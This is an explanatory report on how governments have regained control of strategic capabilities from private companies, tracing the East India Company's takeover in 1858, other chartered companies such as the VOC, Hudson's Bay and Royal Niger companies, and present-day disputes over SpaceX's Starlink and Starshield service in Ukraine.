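# How States Have Reclaimed Strategic Capabilities from Private Companies

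## What does it mean for a state to reclaim a capability?

Governments have often relied on private companies for parts of their security. From the seventeenth century, European rulers let trading companies raise armies and govern territory overseas. Private firms later built many of the railways that carried troops and the wireless stations that communicated with warships. Today the American company SpaceX runs the satellite network that Ukraine's army relies on. Many of these governments eventually wanted control of these capabilities, which some had never held before. Their methods ranged from rewriting a contract to abolishing the company.

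Ownership is a poor guide to who controls a strategic system. For much of the twentieth century private shareholders owned the telephone company AT&T, which ran most of the US network as a regulated monopoly. David Kris, a former US national security official, counts it among the companies that "often had little choice but to comply" with the government's wishes, above all in war or crisis (*Non-State Entities and National Security*, 2026). The government may have less control over Starshield, the military-grade version of SpaceX's Starlink service, even though the Pentagon is its biggest customer and has spent billions of dollars on the two services. In October 2026 Starshield terminals on Ukrainian drones stopped working at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. Officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (The Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine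 came from inside White House*, 2026), but other sources told CBS News that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, made the decision (*Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*, 2026). If the CBS sources are right, Musk decided how Ukraine could use a system that the US government was paying for. A month later a senior Democrat in Congress was still threatening to withhold SpaceX's funding until someone disclosed who had given the order (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk's SpaceX without answers*, 2026).

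### Capability, control, ownership and dependence

A *strategic capability* is something a state needs for its defence, government or communications and cannot quickly replace. Soldiers need boots, for example, but boots are not a strategic capability because another factory can make them. A capability can also stop being strategic when substitutes appear, as railways partly did once lorries and aircraft could move an army.

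*Control* is the power to decide how a capability is used, to refuse its use, or to switch it off, whoever owns it. *Ownership* is legal title, with the right to take the profits and to sell. It normally also carries residual control, which is the right to decide whatever a contract leaves unsettled.

Ownership and control used to coincide more often than they do now. Kris describes a shift from selling products to armed forces to selling them subscriptions to services. A government that buys a tank can drive it wherever it likes, though it may still need the maker for spare parts. A government that subscribes to a satellite link or a cloud computing service depends on the supplier to provide it every day, and the supplier can change the service remotely.

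*Dependence* is how much a state would lose if the company withdrew the capability, given the substitutes available. The speed cap in Ukraine gave a rough measure of that loss. Interceptor drones could no longer keep up with Russia's jet-powered attack drones, and the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, expected Ukraine to rely more on fighter jets and shoulder-fired missiles, as Cook noted in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (2026). Those were the substitutes, and Ukraine was already short of air defences. Dependence can also affect the price a state is charged, long before a company refuses service. *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (Jeans, 2026) reports that, during the US war with Iran, SpaceX executives told the Pentagon it was paying about $5,000 per terminal for a grade of service worth closer to $25,000.

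To reclaim a capability is to gain control of it from a company, whether or not legal ownership changes hands. A state can acquire ownership and still lack control in practice if the only people who know how to run the system answer to someone else.

### Why governments hand such powers over

Money is probably the oldest reason states have let private companies hold strategic capabilities. A *chartered company* was founded by a state grant that gave it a trade monopoly and often powers of government. The crown that signed the charter got ships and forts that merchants paid for.

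Private suppliers can also be quick. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Musk supplied Starlink terminals to Ukraine free of charge and without a military contract. But within months he refused Ukraine's request for Starlink support in an attack on Russian warships at Sevastopol, in Crimea, and no contract required him to provide it. Fortune (2023) reported that the US military has since contracted and paid for the service.

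Expertise matters more now than it did a generation ago. Kris argues that companies have overtaken governments in technology, data and talent. Firms such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon can see what happens online better than some government agencies can, and the US director of national intelligence acknowledged in 2024 that the private sector has skills the government cannot find in-house.

Deniability is harder to document because a government that uses a company for this purpose has good reason to conceal it. Russian officials denied links to the Wagner Group, a private military company (a firm that sells combat, armed protection, training or military support), for years. In 2023, President Vladimir Putin said the state had financed Wagner.

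These motives create a problem that four scholars of international relations call the governor's dilemma. In the standard theory of delegation, the difficulty is that the agent knows more than the principal who hired it and can exploit that. Their paper *Competence versus control* (2020) argues that power is the more basic problem. A competent agent can do the principal great good or great harm, and either ability gives it leverage, even over a principal who sees everything it does. But constraining the agent stops it from developing and using the abilities that made it worth hiring. As Abbott, Genschel and colleagues put it in *The governor's dilemma*, a principal that emphasises control risks policy failure, and one that emphasises competence risks losing control.

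If they are right, a company will be hardest to discipline when it is most useful, and a state that punishes it severely may end up with something worse than the company had been running. This prediction comes from theory, and the histories of the trading companies and the railways offer some chance to check it.

### How well the word "reclaim" fits

"Reclaim" suggests that the state once had the capability. For some technologies it did, or nearly did. Kris points out that government played a key part in developing radar, satellite navigation and the internet. But Guglielmo Marconi built up wireless telegraphy as a private business, SpaceX launched Starlink satellite broadband as a commercial service, and companies trained today's leading AI models. Kris allows that the shift in leadership on security technology from governments to companies can be overstated, since DuPont invented the Teflon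 used in the Apollo programme and governments are probably still ahead in cryptography. He calls the present pattern insourcing, in which the state draws in abilities that companies already have, and contrasts it with the older practice of contracting out the state's own tasks.

The word "reclaim" is imprecise even for the chartered companies, where it seems to fit best. Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) observe in *Oligarchic sovereignty* that early modern thinkers distinguished a personal sphere of individuals from a political sphere of organisations, rather than public states from private firms. In the political sphere, companies and states competed as equals. Thomas Hobbes was among those unhappy with this, and described corporations as lesser commonwealths inside a greater one, "like worms in the entrails of a natural man". When the English crown chartered the East India Company in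 1600, it had no powers of government in India to delegate. The company became what the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman call a *company-state*, a chartered company that governed territory, raised armies and made treaties. Britain later took over powers that the company had largely built up for itself.

A state that once ran a service may still have trained staff and working laws. If companies built the service from nothing, the state has to gain expertise as well as control, and it may have to get that expertise from the people whose power it is trying to limit.

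### The means, from lightest to heaviest

The table orders the means by how much of the company's property and independence each takes. The last row is an exception, because a state that builds a substitute takes nothing from the company.

| Means | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Enforceable promises about use, support and price | Ownership, other customers, every decision the contract leaves open |
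| Licensing and supervision | Power to set conditions for the whole business and to withdraw permission | Ownership, profits, daily management |
| Board seat or minority stake | Inside information, a vote, sometimes a veto | Management and most of the profits |
| Requisition | Immediate use or direction of the property during an emergency | Title, a claim to payment, the expectation of getting the property back |
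| Compulsory purchase | Lasting title, and residual control with it | The purchase money |
| Abolition or absorption | The company's powers, and often its staff and assets | Nothing as a company, though shareholders may receive compensation |
| Building a substitute | Less dependence, and so a stronger bargaining position | Everything except its position as sole supplier |

A government can get more control from a six-month requisition order than from holding a block of shares for ten years, so control does not increase steadily from row to row.

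Contract terms are the least expensive way for a state to reclaim a capability, but they depend most on the state anticipating what it will need. US defence and procurement policies now require suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of what they sell, which overrides a company's list of forbidden uses. Britain has concentrated on "through-life support", so that suppliers cannot abandon systems that the forces still use. A company can decline to sign. Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

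Licensing reaches further because it covers a company's whole business, including work unrelated to the government. AT&T operated under this kind of supervision, and Kris suggests that in extreme cases a state could similarly regulate an essential security company as a public utility. He is also uneasy about the leverage this gives the government. US officials have threatened broadcasters' licences over war reporting and late-night comedy, and a government with the power to close a company on security grounds can threaten to use it for other reasons.

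Shares give a government less control over a company than one might expect. In 1914 the British government bought a majority of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company to secure fuel for the Royal Navy. It appointed two directors with a veto but left commercial decisions to the managers. Kris notes that the United States has reportedly taken equity stakes in key firms in recent years, sometimes with extra governance rights. Those rights may give it more control than the shares do. Atal and colleagues point out that many technology companies have two classes of stock, which protect the founder's controlling stake from dilution, so a government could hold a large minority of the shares and still lose every vote.

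In a requisition, the state temporarily uses or directs private property in an emergency, normally with payment. Britain requisitioned the liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2* in 1982 to carry troops to the Falklands and returned them to their owners after the war. Merchant crews sailed with them. This reliance on crews is a general weakness of requisition, because an order secures a ship immediately but does much less to secure the skill and goodwill of the people who work it.

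A compulsory purchase is permanent, and disputes about it are usually over the price. In 1868, Parliament authorised the Post Office to buy out Britain's inland telegraph companies and set the price at twenty years' worth of their net profits. Compulsory purchase is the most common form of *nationalization*, the lasting transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. *Soft nationalization* means growing state control over companies that stay privately owned. States usually gain this control by accumulating lighter measures, such as contract clauses, security reviews and minority stakes.

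When a state abolishes or absorbs a company, the company no longer makes its own decisions. Britain did this to the East India Company in 1858, when it took over the government of India. The state also inherits everything the company was doing, including what it was doing badly.

A substitute provider takes time to develop, so it cannot help in an emergency that has already started. Kris proposes amending the Defense Production Act, the main US law for steering industry towards defence needs, so that the government could fund alternative providers when one company dominates a critical field. Splitting the work among vendors from the start is cheaper. The Pentagon's current cloud computing programme uses several vendors, whereas an abandoned earlier plan would have relied on one. Kris accepts that coordinating vendors may reduce efficiency, but it also means no single supplier can hold up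 the whole system. A state with a working alternative may never need more forceful measures.

### Four questions for every case

The first question is what made the state act. Governments often give the public more respectable reasons than the ones they acted on, so the timing of a decision can be better evidence of motive than the speech that announced it. The second question is which means the state used and in what order, since states often try milder measures first and turn to stronger ones when those fail.

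The third is what the state spent and lost. Compensation is the visible part, but a full account also includes debts the state took on, any competence that disappeared when the company's people left, and the lost confidence of other customers. That loss of confidence can be large for a company that sells abroad. *The US space industry will suffer for Ukraine's Starlink outage, experts say* (Tucker, 2026) reports one complaint from a US ally after the Ukrainian restrictions: "We naturally insist that it works if we're paying for it".

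The fourth question, whether control held, is the hardest to answer. If nobody has resisted the government's control, we can only assume it exists. The useful evidence comes from disagreements between the government and the company or its former managers. It also helps to ask which part of the government got its way. In Reuters's account of the Starshield order, Pentagon leaders received a message that the service needed slowing down, so even a clear victory for "the state" would have meant the White House instructing the department that was the main customer. Atal and colleagues raise the more troubling possibility that the owners of large technology companies use their wealth to influence the government itself. A state in that position could hold every formal power in the table and still do what the company's owner preferred.

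### How the cases were chosen

The historical cases are chartered companies, private military companies, early wireless and the railways, and the contemporary case is Starlink and Starshield. In each, a company held a strategic capability, and enough evidence survives to trace how the government responded. Some cases show states responding differently to similar problems. Russia absorbed Wagner, while the United States only regulated the security firm Blackwater, and some governments kept the railways they had taken over in wartime while others gave them back. The report also considers frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, as a present-day question because governments have only begun to act on them.

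The selection leans towards Britain and the United States, whose legislatures debated these matters in public and whose records are in English. Both also had courts that protected property, and both usually paid owners, so the methods may look gentler and the costs higher than they would in a sample with more governments that simply seized what they wanted. The selection also favours disputes, because historians have little to write about when a company serves its government without one. The cases can therefore show how states took control and what it cost them, but not how often handing a capability to a company goes wrong.

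## Why did Britain take until 1858 to take over the East India Company?

The British state took over much of the East India Company's power before 1858. By 1784 ministers could rewrite the Company's orders to its governors in India, and Parliament later took away its trade and then its right to choose officials. Yet the Company went on governing there in its own name until 1858, and some causes of the delay had little to do with its strength.

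### From a trade licence to the taxes of Bengal

In September 1599, 101 subscribers promised £30,133 for voyages to the East Indies. On 31 December 1600, Elizabeth I gave the new East India Company a monopoly of English trade between the Cape of Good Hope and the Straits of Magellan. The grant was for fifteen years, and the Crown could cancel it on two years' notice if the trade did not profit the realm. Ilbert (1922), a former member of the council that governed India, finds in his legal history *The Government of India* that this charter gave the Company little beyond the rule-making powers of an ordinary trading corporation.

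Later charters gave the Company much wider powers. From 1661 it could raise its own forces and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. It gained Bombay in 1669 and the right to mint money in 1677. In 1689 the directors told their Bombay council that revenue "must make us a nation" (quoted in Swati Srivastava, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, 2022).

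They found this revenue in Bengal, which by the late 1720s supplied 70 per cent of the Company's trade. In 1756 the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal attacked the Company's fort at Calcutta with French support. Robert Clive recaptured the city for the Company in January 1757 and won control of Bengal at the battle of Plassey in June. In 1765 the Mughal emperor, by then too weak to refuse, granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. Indian officials collected the taxes until 1772, when the Company put its own men in charge of the revenue and of new civil courts.

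Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the Company had fifty thousand soldiers, twenty million subjects and an income of between five and six million pounds a year. He may have rounded up, since the historian W. E. H. Lecky, quoted by Ilbert, put the army at about 30,000, and Srivastava says the Company taxed ten million Bengalis, which was still twice the population of England. She also reports that the English share of Asian trade rose from a quarter in 1650 to a third in 1780 and two-thirds in 1820. The last figure overstates the Company's own share, because private British merchants could trade with India by then. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) treats a similar estimate for the 1820s as an upper bound.

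### A loan with conditions

Shareholders in London expected Bengal to make them rich. They voted, over the directors' objections, to raise the dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12.5 per cent in 1767. Ministers also wanted money from Bengal. In 1767 Parliament capped the dividend at 10 per cent and let the Company keep its new territories for two years in return for £400,000 a year. It renewed the agreement in 1769 for another five years.

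The Company was heading for bankruptcy, though everyone assumed it was profitable. Its employees were making fortunes, and a parliamentary committee later traced nearly £6 million in presents that Bengal's princes and others had given them between 1757 and 1766. The Company fought an expensive war in southern India, and then the famine of 1770 killed more than a third of Bengal's people, by Ilbert's account. The directors still kept declaring dividends of 12 per cent or more.

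In 1772 a general banking crisis made lenders, especially the Bank of England, reluctant to extend the Company's credit. In July the directors admitted that the Company was £1,293,000 short of the payments due over the next three months. In August they told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save it.

In 1773 Parliament lent the Company £1.4 million at 4 per cent (Srivastava gives £1.5 million). Until the Company repaid the loan, it could not pay a dividend above 6 per cent and had to show the Treasury its accounts every half-year. A second law, the Regulating Act, changed how Bengal was governed. Parliament named a governor-general, Warren Hastings, and four councillors for five years, and only the king could remove them, at the directors' request. The Act also let the Crown set up a Supreme Court at Calcutta and choose its judges. The directors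 had to send ministers copies of their Indian correspondence on revenue, war and government within fourteen days of receiving it. The Company kept its monopoly, its army and the taxes, and was to regain the power to make the senior appointments after the five years.

The arrangement worked badly. Hastings had one vote in five, and three of the councillors, newly arrived from England, regularly outvoted him. Parliament also had not settled whether the council or the court was supreme. When the court's officers tried to serve a writ on one landholder, a company of sepoys (Indian soldiers) drove them off on the council's orders. Parliament sided with the council in 1781. By then the Company had repaid its loan, and ministers had lost the leverage it gave them.

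### Fox's bill and Pitt's Act

In 1782 the House of Commons demanded the recall of Hastings, whom Parliament had chosen as governor-general nine years earlier, but could not get him removed. The Company's directors agreed to recall him in August, then changed their minds in October. Ilbert attributes the reversal to the shareholders, who overruled the directors and defied the Commons.

In 1783 Charles James Fox, who led a coalition government with North, introduced a bill to replace the Company's directors and shareholders with seven commissioners. The bill named the commissioners, made them almost impossible to remove for four years, and let them appoint and dismiss everyone in the Company's service. It passed the Commons easily. Opponents called it a device for giving Fox's friends all the jobs in India, and George III intervened to have the House of Lords defeat it. He then dismissed the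 government.

William Pitt, the next prime minister, had denounced Fox's bill, but his own India Act of 1784 rested on the same principle. It created a Board of Control of six commissioners, including the chancellor of the exchequer and a secretary of state. The Board could read all the Company's papers and alter the directors' dispatches on war, government or revenue. If the directors delayed, it could send its own orders. It could also send secret orders through a committee of three directors, who had to keep them from the other directors. The Crown could recall any official, and the shareholders could no longer overturn a decision the Board had approved.

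Pitt let the directors keep their trade and their patronage, the right to fill posts in India. Fox's plan to take that patronage away had frightened people, and leaving this out probably helped Pitt's Act pass.

The directors challenged the new arrangement in 1788, after the Board ordered four royal regiments to India at the Company's expense. They argued that an Act of 1781 spared them from paying for troops they had not requested. Parliament limited how many troops the Board could charge to Indian revenues but upheld its power, which preserved the Board's control over the Company, at least in London.

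### What the charter renewals took away

The Company held its privileges for fixed terms, so ministers could ask more of it each time a term ran out. The table follows Ilbert's account of the four Charter Acts.

| Act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Almost nothing | Monopoly, patronage and territories for twenty years |
| 1813 | The monopoly of trade with India | The monopolies of tea and the China trade, the territories, and patronage, with Crown approval for the highest posts |
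| 1833 | All its trade, and any claim to hold the territories for itself rather than in trust for the Crown | Administration, patronage and a guaranteed dividend |
| 1853 | Patronage over the civil service, which went to open competition, and six of eighteen directors' seats, which the Crown would fill | Administration, until Parliament decided otherwise |

In 1813 the Company argued that its trading profits paid for the government of India, so Parliament could not take away its trade without ruining that government. But its bookkeeping was so muddled that nobody could tell whether it made any profit from trade, as distinct from tax revenue. Parliament told it to keep separate accounts for trade and government from then on.

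The Act of 1833 gave the shareholders a fixed 10.5 per cent a year, £630,000 in all, out of Indian taxes, and allowed Parliament to buy them out at £200 for every £100 of stock. Their income no longer depended on how well the Company traded or governed, which must have weakened their reasons for resisting further change. An account from 1856 on The Victorian Web describes the Company as "trustees for the Crown", governing India under the Board of Control.

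### Why ministers did not finish the job

Some of the delay came from politicians' financial ties to the Company. An inquiry in 1693 found that the Company had been paying £1,200 a year to prominent MPs and ministers. Marcuzzi and Terzi also report that when MPs once voted down a Crown takeover, nearly a quarter of them held Company stock. The stockholders could probably slow a takeover but not prevent one by themselves. They were well short of a majority, Parliament passed the two Acts of 1773 by enormous margins, and it was the king and the Lords who stopped Fox's bill.

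Ministers also had reason to fear the Company's collapse. It had bought part of the national debt and borrowed heavily from the Bank of England, and Pownall, a writer of the time, thought its fall would mean "the ruin of the whole edifice of the British Empire". The state needed the Company's trade too, as the main way of bringing Indian revenue home. According to Srivastava, this was why North left the monopoly alone in 1773. The need for this trade cannot explain much of the delay after 1833, when the Company had stopped trading.

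Ownership of the conquered land was a harder problem. The right to tax Bengal had come from the Mughal emperor, and the Company claimed that whatever it gained by dealing with Indian rulers was its own property, although the government had spent huge sums defending those gains. Many politicians were also uneasy about breaking a charter. Edmund Burke, who later led the attack on Hastings, defended the Company's chartered privileges in 1767. The Commons resolved in May 1773 that conquests belonged to the state, but the Regulating Act carefully avoided the question. Ilbert describes how the Company used this confusion to justify under Mghal authority what British law would not have allowed. Parliament did not write the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" into the terms on which the Company held India until 1813.

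War with France usually helped the Company, since ministers were reluctant to weaken a national champion while the country was fighting. In October 1782, with Britain and France at war in India, the directors said the moment was too critical to remove Hastings. In 1793, just after another war with France had begun, Parliament renewed the Company's charter without serious opposition. In 1813, however, war had the opposite effect. Napoleon had closed European ports to British merchants, who demanded access to Asian ports, and the Company lost its monopoly on trade with India.

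Distance weakened every order from London. A letter took about five months to reach India and a reply took as long to return, so a governor could start a war and make peace before anyone at home could object. Parliament declared in 1784 that schemes of conquest were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, nevertheless pursued annexation so vigorously that the Company was soon in financial trouble again. Distance explains London's weak control better than it explains the Company's survival, because a governor working directly for the Crown would have been just as far away.

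By the nineteenth century, abolishing the Company would have gained ministers little, because they already directed policy and Indian taxes paid for it. Any reformer would also have had to decide who would control its patronage, the question that had brought down Fox. The Act of 1853 removed much of that difficulty by filling civil service posts through competitive examination.

### Did the Company provoke the state by claiming to be sovereign?

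Srivastava thinks most histories leave something out when they explain the state's intervention by the Company's misrule. She collected the records of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 and looked for discussions of the Company's sovereignty. The directors seldom used the word, so she also included broader claims about "rights". Between 1750 and 1775, these discussions became more frequent around peace agreements with the French and the Dutch and after the grant of the *diwani*, peaking in 1773.

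She argues that peacemaking changed how the Company saw itself. To divide territory with a French company or an Indian prince, its officials had to state what the Company held and by what authority. They had earlier treated that authority as a loan from the Crown, but after the conquest of Bengal they increasingly described it as the Company's own. The British state had long tolerated vagueness about who was sovereign overseas, but in her view it could not accept a rival claim from the Company's directors in London.

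Hastings wrote openly that the Company's rights over Benares came from the law and custom of the Mughal empire, not from any Act of Parliament. Burke read this passage aloud at Hastings's impeachment, which opened before the House of Lords in 1788. By then Burke had turned against the Company, which he called "a state in the disguise of a merchant". He argued that Parliament had lent the Company only subordinate power, and could not have lent it absolute power, because a holder of absolute power would not have to answer to Parliament. He also rejected the idea that Asian custom excused arbitrary rule, because he held that the same law of nations applied in Asia as in Europe. His case required Britain's government in India to answer to Parliament, but did not require Britain to leave. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795.

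Some of Srivastava's evidence can be read the other way. Discussion of the Company's rights peaked in the year when Parliament was legislating against it, so some of that talk was surely self-defence. She emphasises that the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" in 1698 but only their "rights" by 1773. Yet they used the phrase "rights and privileges" again in their petition against the 1783 bill, which she also quotes. The directors had already claimed in the mid-1680s that the sovereignty of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England and Wales, and no comparable crackdown followed. The Company's finances had changed by 1773, when it had an enormous revenue but an empty treasury.

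Misrule and debt do not fully explain Parliament's intervention either. The Company had borrowed from the government before without accepting any supervision. A lender worried about repayment would want a dividend cap and regular accounts, but would not need the resolution the Commons passed, which declared that the Company's civil and military powers belonged "of right" to the state. The directors replied that they would rather go without the loan than accept the terms. Misrule by itself also did little to prompt reform. Famine struck Bengal in 1770, but Parliament imposed its reforms only after the Company ran out of money.

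Debt probably determined when Parliament acted in 1773, while the dispute over sovereignty probably influenced what it demanded. That dispute explains much less about the 1858 takeover. The meeting records end in 1795, so they don't cover the takeover, and the Company had explicitly held its territories in trust for the Crown since 1833, so by 1858 there was no rival claim to suppress.

### The rebellion and the takeover

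Part of the Company's army rebelled in 1857. The Company had around 45,000 British soldiers and more than 230,000 Indian ones, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Sepoy Mutiny*, but the National Army Museum counts only 35,000 British soldiers in the subcontinent when the fighting began. The mutiny reached all ten of the Bengal Army's light cavalry regiments and most of its 74 Indian infantry regiments. The Company's other two armies, Madras and Bombay, stayed largely out of it.

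Ministers had been able to overrule the Company on war and government for more than seventy years, so they shared responsibility for what had gone wrong. They blamed the system of double government and ended the Company's role in it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote the Company's unsuccessful defence. The change took three bills, of which only the last passed. The first won a large majority on its second reading, but the government behind it fell on another matter. The second, which would have let the citizens of Manchester and other large towns elect some of India's rulers, was dropped after critics ridiculed it.

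The third bill became law on 2 August 1858 as *An Act for the better Government of India*. It transferred the Company's territories, property and powers to the Crown and gave a secretary of state the work of both the directors and the Board of Control. Parliament kept people who knew the job. The Company's London staff and the Board's staff became the secretary of state's office, the directors elected seven of the fifteen members of his advisory council, and the authorities in India went on making the appointments they had made before.

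The soldiers were harder to transfer. The Act made the Company's forces the Queen's, with the same pay and conditions. Brereton's *The White Mutiny* describes the governor-general reading out the Queen's proclamation of the new order at a ceremony in Allahabad on 1 November 1858. Many of the European troops denied that Parliament could hand them over without asking them. They wanted to re-enlist and receive a bounty, as new recruits did, and in 1859 they protested. The government refused the bounty and offered to discharge them. In 1860 Parliament abolished the separate European force, and many of its men joined the regular army the following year.

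Direct rule changed who governed Indians, but they remained under British rule until 1947. The secretary of state answered to a Parliament in which India had no seats.

Indians also paid for the transfer. Parliament let the shareholders keep their stock and dividend, and charged the dividend and all the Company's debts to "the Revenues of India alone". The dividend was £630,000 a year, or about £25 million over the forty years from 1834. An Act of 1873 provided for buying out the shareholders, and the Company ceased to exist on 1 June 1874, almost sixteen years after it had stopped governing India.

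## How did the other chartered companies lose their powers?

Four other chartered companies lost the right to govern between 1796 and 1924. A revolutionary government took over the Dutch East India Company when it was nearly bankrupt. Canada bought out the Hudson's Bay Company, and Britain paid the Royal Niger Company for its powers. The British South Africa Company was eager to give up its powers by the end.

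### Why company-states rose and declined

*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) explains why rulers gave companies so much power. In the seventeenth century, few rulers could pay for forts on the other side of the world or control the officials they sent there. A joint-stock company could raise long-term capital and pay for its own protection. Its agents could also approach an Asian ruler as overlord, partner or humble petitioner without embarrassing a king at home. The kings of France, Portugal and Denmark tried to copy the model but would not let investors run the companies. French kings broke so many promises to shareholders that nobles who owed a fine could eventually buy shares instead of paying it.

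From the mid-eighteenth century, the companies conquered more land and fought more expensive wars, and governing came to cost them more than they earned. In the nineteenth century, states developed professional civil services and could rule distant territory themselves.

The book *Outsourcing Empire* adds an argument about legitimacy. According to a review in Connections, it finds that British thinkers increasingly distinguished political power, which they saw as public, from the market, which they saw as private. The East India Company both governed and traded. Its critics wanted to open its trade to competition and give its powers of government to the state.

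### The Dutch company's debts

The Dutch East India Company (VOC) fits the argument about cost well. The Dutch parliament created it in 1602 by merging several competing ventures, and gave it a monopoly of the republic's shipping to Asia. In the seventeenth century it had the strongest navy between East Africa and the Americas. But for most of the eighteenth century, by Phillips and Sharman's account, its territories cost more to administer than its trade brought in. Marcuzzi and Terzi add that close family ties between the country's political and commercial elites helped to defeat attempts at reform.

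In January 1795 Dutch revolutionaries and a French army overthrew the old government and founded the Batavian Republic. The former head of state fled to England and wrote letters asking Dutch officials overseas to admit British forces. Britain used the letters to take over more than half of the Dutch territories in the East, though not Java. The new republic now had a company that was nearly bankrupt and had lost much of its empire.

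The date of the takeover varies from source to source because it happened in stages. Marcuzzi and Terzi say the state nationalised the company in 1795, the year of the revolution, but the state gained control only on 1 March 1796, when a state committee of 21 members replaced the directors and took over the management. Colenbrander's *Inventaris van de archieven van het Comité tot de Zaken*, a catalogue made for the Dutch National Archives, dates the committee's archive to 1796–1800. The company still existed in law until the end of 1799. The government had extended its charter to 31 December of that year, when it lapsed, according to *The East Indies*.

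The Dutch republic took on the company's debts along with its possessions, according to a chronology in *Rise and Fall Of Dutch East India Company*, from Dutch in Kerala. After the Napoleonic Wars, the territories became the basis of a colonial empire that the Dutch government ran directly. The company could hardly have continued without public money, so arguments about the proper limits of private power probably mattered little here.

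### Hudson's Bay: a sale with land held back

The Hudson's Bay Company had mostly avoided the wars that were so expensive for the Dutch. In 1670 Charles II had made its members "absolute lords and proprietors" of Rupert's Land, the country around Hudson Bay. The historian David Armitage, reviewing *Outsourcing Empire* in the TLS (2021), says the company once controlled a twelfth of the Earth's land surface.

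Phillips and Sharman report that by the 1860s, officials in London and in the Canadian colonies had come to doubt that the Hudson's Bay Company could keep its territory out of American hands. Canadians also wanted the land for themselves. Canada History Project's *Rupert's Land* mentions a shortage of good farmland in what is now Ontario, and plans for a transcontinental railway.

An Act of 1868 allowed the Hudson's Bay Company to surrender its powers to the Queen, so that she could admit its territory to Canada. The company signed the deed of surrender on 19 November 1869. Canada paid the company £300,000 under the deed, which is printed in Department of Justice Canada's *Rupert's Land and North-Western Territory*, although Phillips and Sharman say the British government bought the company out.

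The company kept its trading posts and could choose blocks of land beside them. For fifty years it could also claim up to a twentieth of the land that Canada opened to settlers in the "fertile belt", the prairie between the US border and the North Saskatchewan River. Its share came to about 2.8 million hectares. Canada promised not to hinder the company's trade or single it out for taxes, and took sole responsibility for any claims by Indigenous people to compensation for land that settlers needed.

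The people who lived in the territory had no part in these negotiations. The Métis, a people of mixed Indigenous and European descent, turned back the governor Canada had sent and formed their own government at Red River, in today's Manitoba. This delayed the transfer until 15 July 1870, as the Manitoba Museum notes.

This does not look much like a strong state displacing a company it no longer needed, because Canada was three years old and could not at first get its governor into the territory. The company went on trading for about another 150 years, eventually as a chain of department stores.

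### The revival of the 1880s

Britain resumed chartering companies to govern territory in 1881, seven years after the East India Company ceased to exist. The British North Borneo Company came first, followed by the Royal Niger Company in 1886, the Imperial British East Africa Company in 1888 and the British South Africa Company in 1889. Germany also used companies in Africa and New Guinea. According to *From Defensive to Transformative Business Diplomacy* (Rönnbäck and Broberg, 2022), the arrangement attracted governments because investors would bear the cost and risk of running a colony in return for whatever they could earn from agreements with local rulers.

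The revival is hard to reconcile with the argument about legitimacy. If respectable opinion had turned against company rule, it had little effect on British ministers, and governments of both main parties were involved in the Niger charter. Armitage calls the revival "cynical", which may be fair, but cynicism would not have been enough to revive company rule if it had become unacceptable. Phillips and Sharman are more careful in their article than in the book as reviewers describe it. They write that company-states never became "normatively unthinkable", only unworkable in practice.

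Their book also argues that the new companies were weak because states would no longer share the powers of war, rule and diplomacy. The Royal Niger Company's record supports only part of this. It had around 300 treaties with African rulers and conquered the emirates of Nupe and Ilorin, and the Foreign Office supervised it very lightly. The government let it fight and negotiate with Africans but would not let it deal freely with France. This limit was old, since the East India Company's powers of war and peace had covered only non-Christian rulers.

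### What Britain paid the Royal Niger Company for

In July 1899 Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, told the Commons that "the real ground" for taking over from the Royal Niger Company was rivalry with France, which "might have led to a great and terrible war" (Hansard, *Royal Niger Company Consolidated Fund*). The company's officers naturally put its trade first. London had already sent its own troops to guard the frontier, which left two administrations in one territory, one facing the French and the other governing Africans. Hicks Beach also admitted that the company had caused trouble on the river. Its charter gave it no monopoly, but its licences and customs rules kept most other traders out, and British and French merchants complained. The rules also cut off the people of Brass, on the coast, from their old trade inland, and they rose against the company.

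Ministers completed the takeover once the danger had passed. They had been considering it since at least April 1898, when, according to Hansard, Hicks Beach told MPs that the company would have to receive proper compensation. *Europe and Africa* records treaties with France in June 1898 and March 1899, a note from the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, to the Treasury on 15 June 1899, and an agreement with the company two weeks later. The Queen revoked the charter by letters patent dated 28 December 1899.

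The charter, as The Gazette printed it, allowed the Crown to revoke it whenever this seemed "expedient". Britain paid £865,000 all the same, in four parts:

- £300,000 to redeem a debt of £250,000 at a premium of 20 per cent. The debt represented what the company had spent on acquiring political rights before 1886, and the territory's customs duties paid the interest.
- £300,000 for what the company had spent on government beyond its customs revenue, with interest at about 2 per cent.
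- £150,000 for land and mineral rights, and for the disruption to its business.
- £115,000 for buildings, steamers, weapons and other equipment.

The second item was the most disputed. An opponent quoted in Hansard's *Royal Niger Company Bill* called it a "bogus deficit", because the company had paid good dividends and built up its reserves while supposedly governing at a loss. He predicted that the British South Africa Company would make the same claim and that the precedent would eventually cost the country £10 million. Manawatu Herald's *Africa* reported that the Commons voted for the money by 223 to 101. Hicks Beach intended the territories to bear the cost as a debt, mostly as a thirty-year loan.

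The company continued to trade. It kept its stations and wharves, and for 99 years it was entitled to half of any royalties the government charged on minerals in a large part of northern Nigeria. The state had bought powers and property, but no shares. Five years later, an MP who believed the state owned shares asked what had happened to the income from them, and Austen Chamberlain, by then the Chancellor, corrected him (Hansard, 1904).

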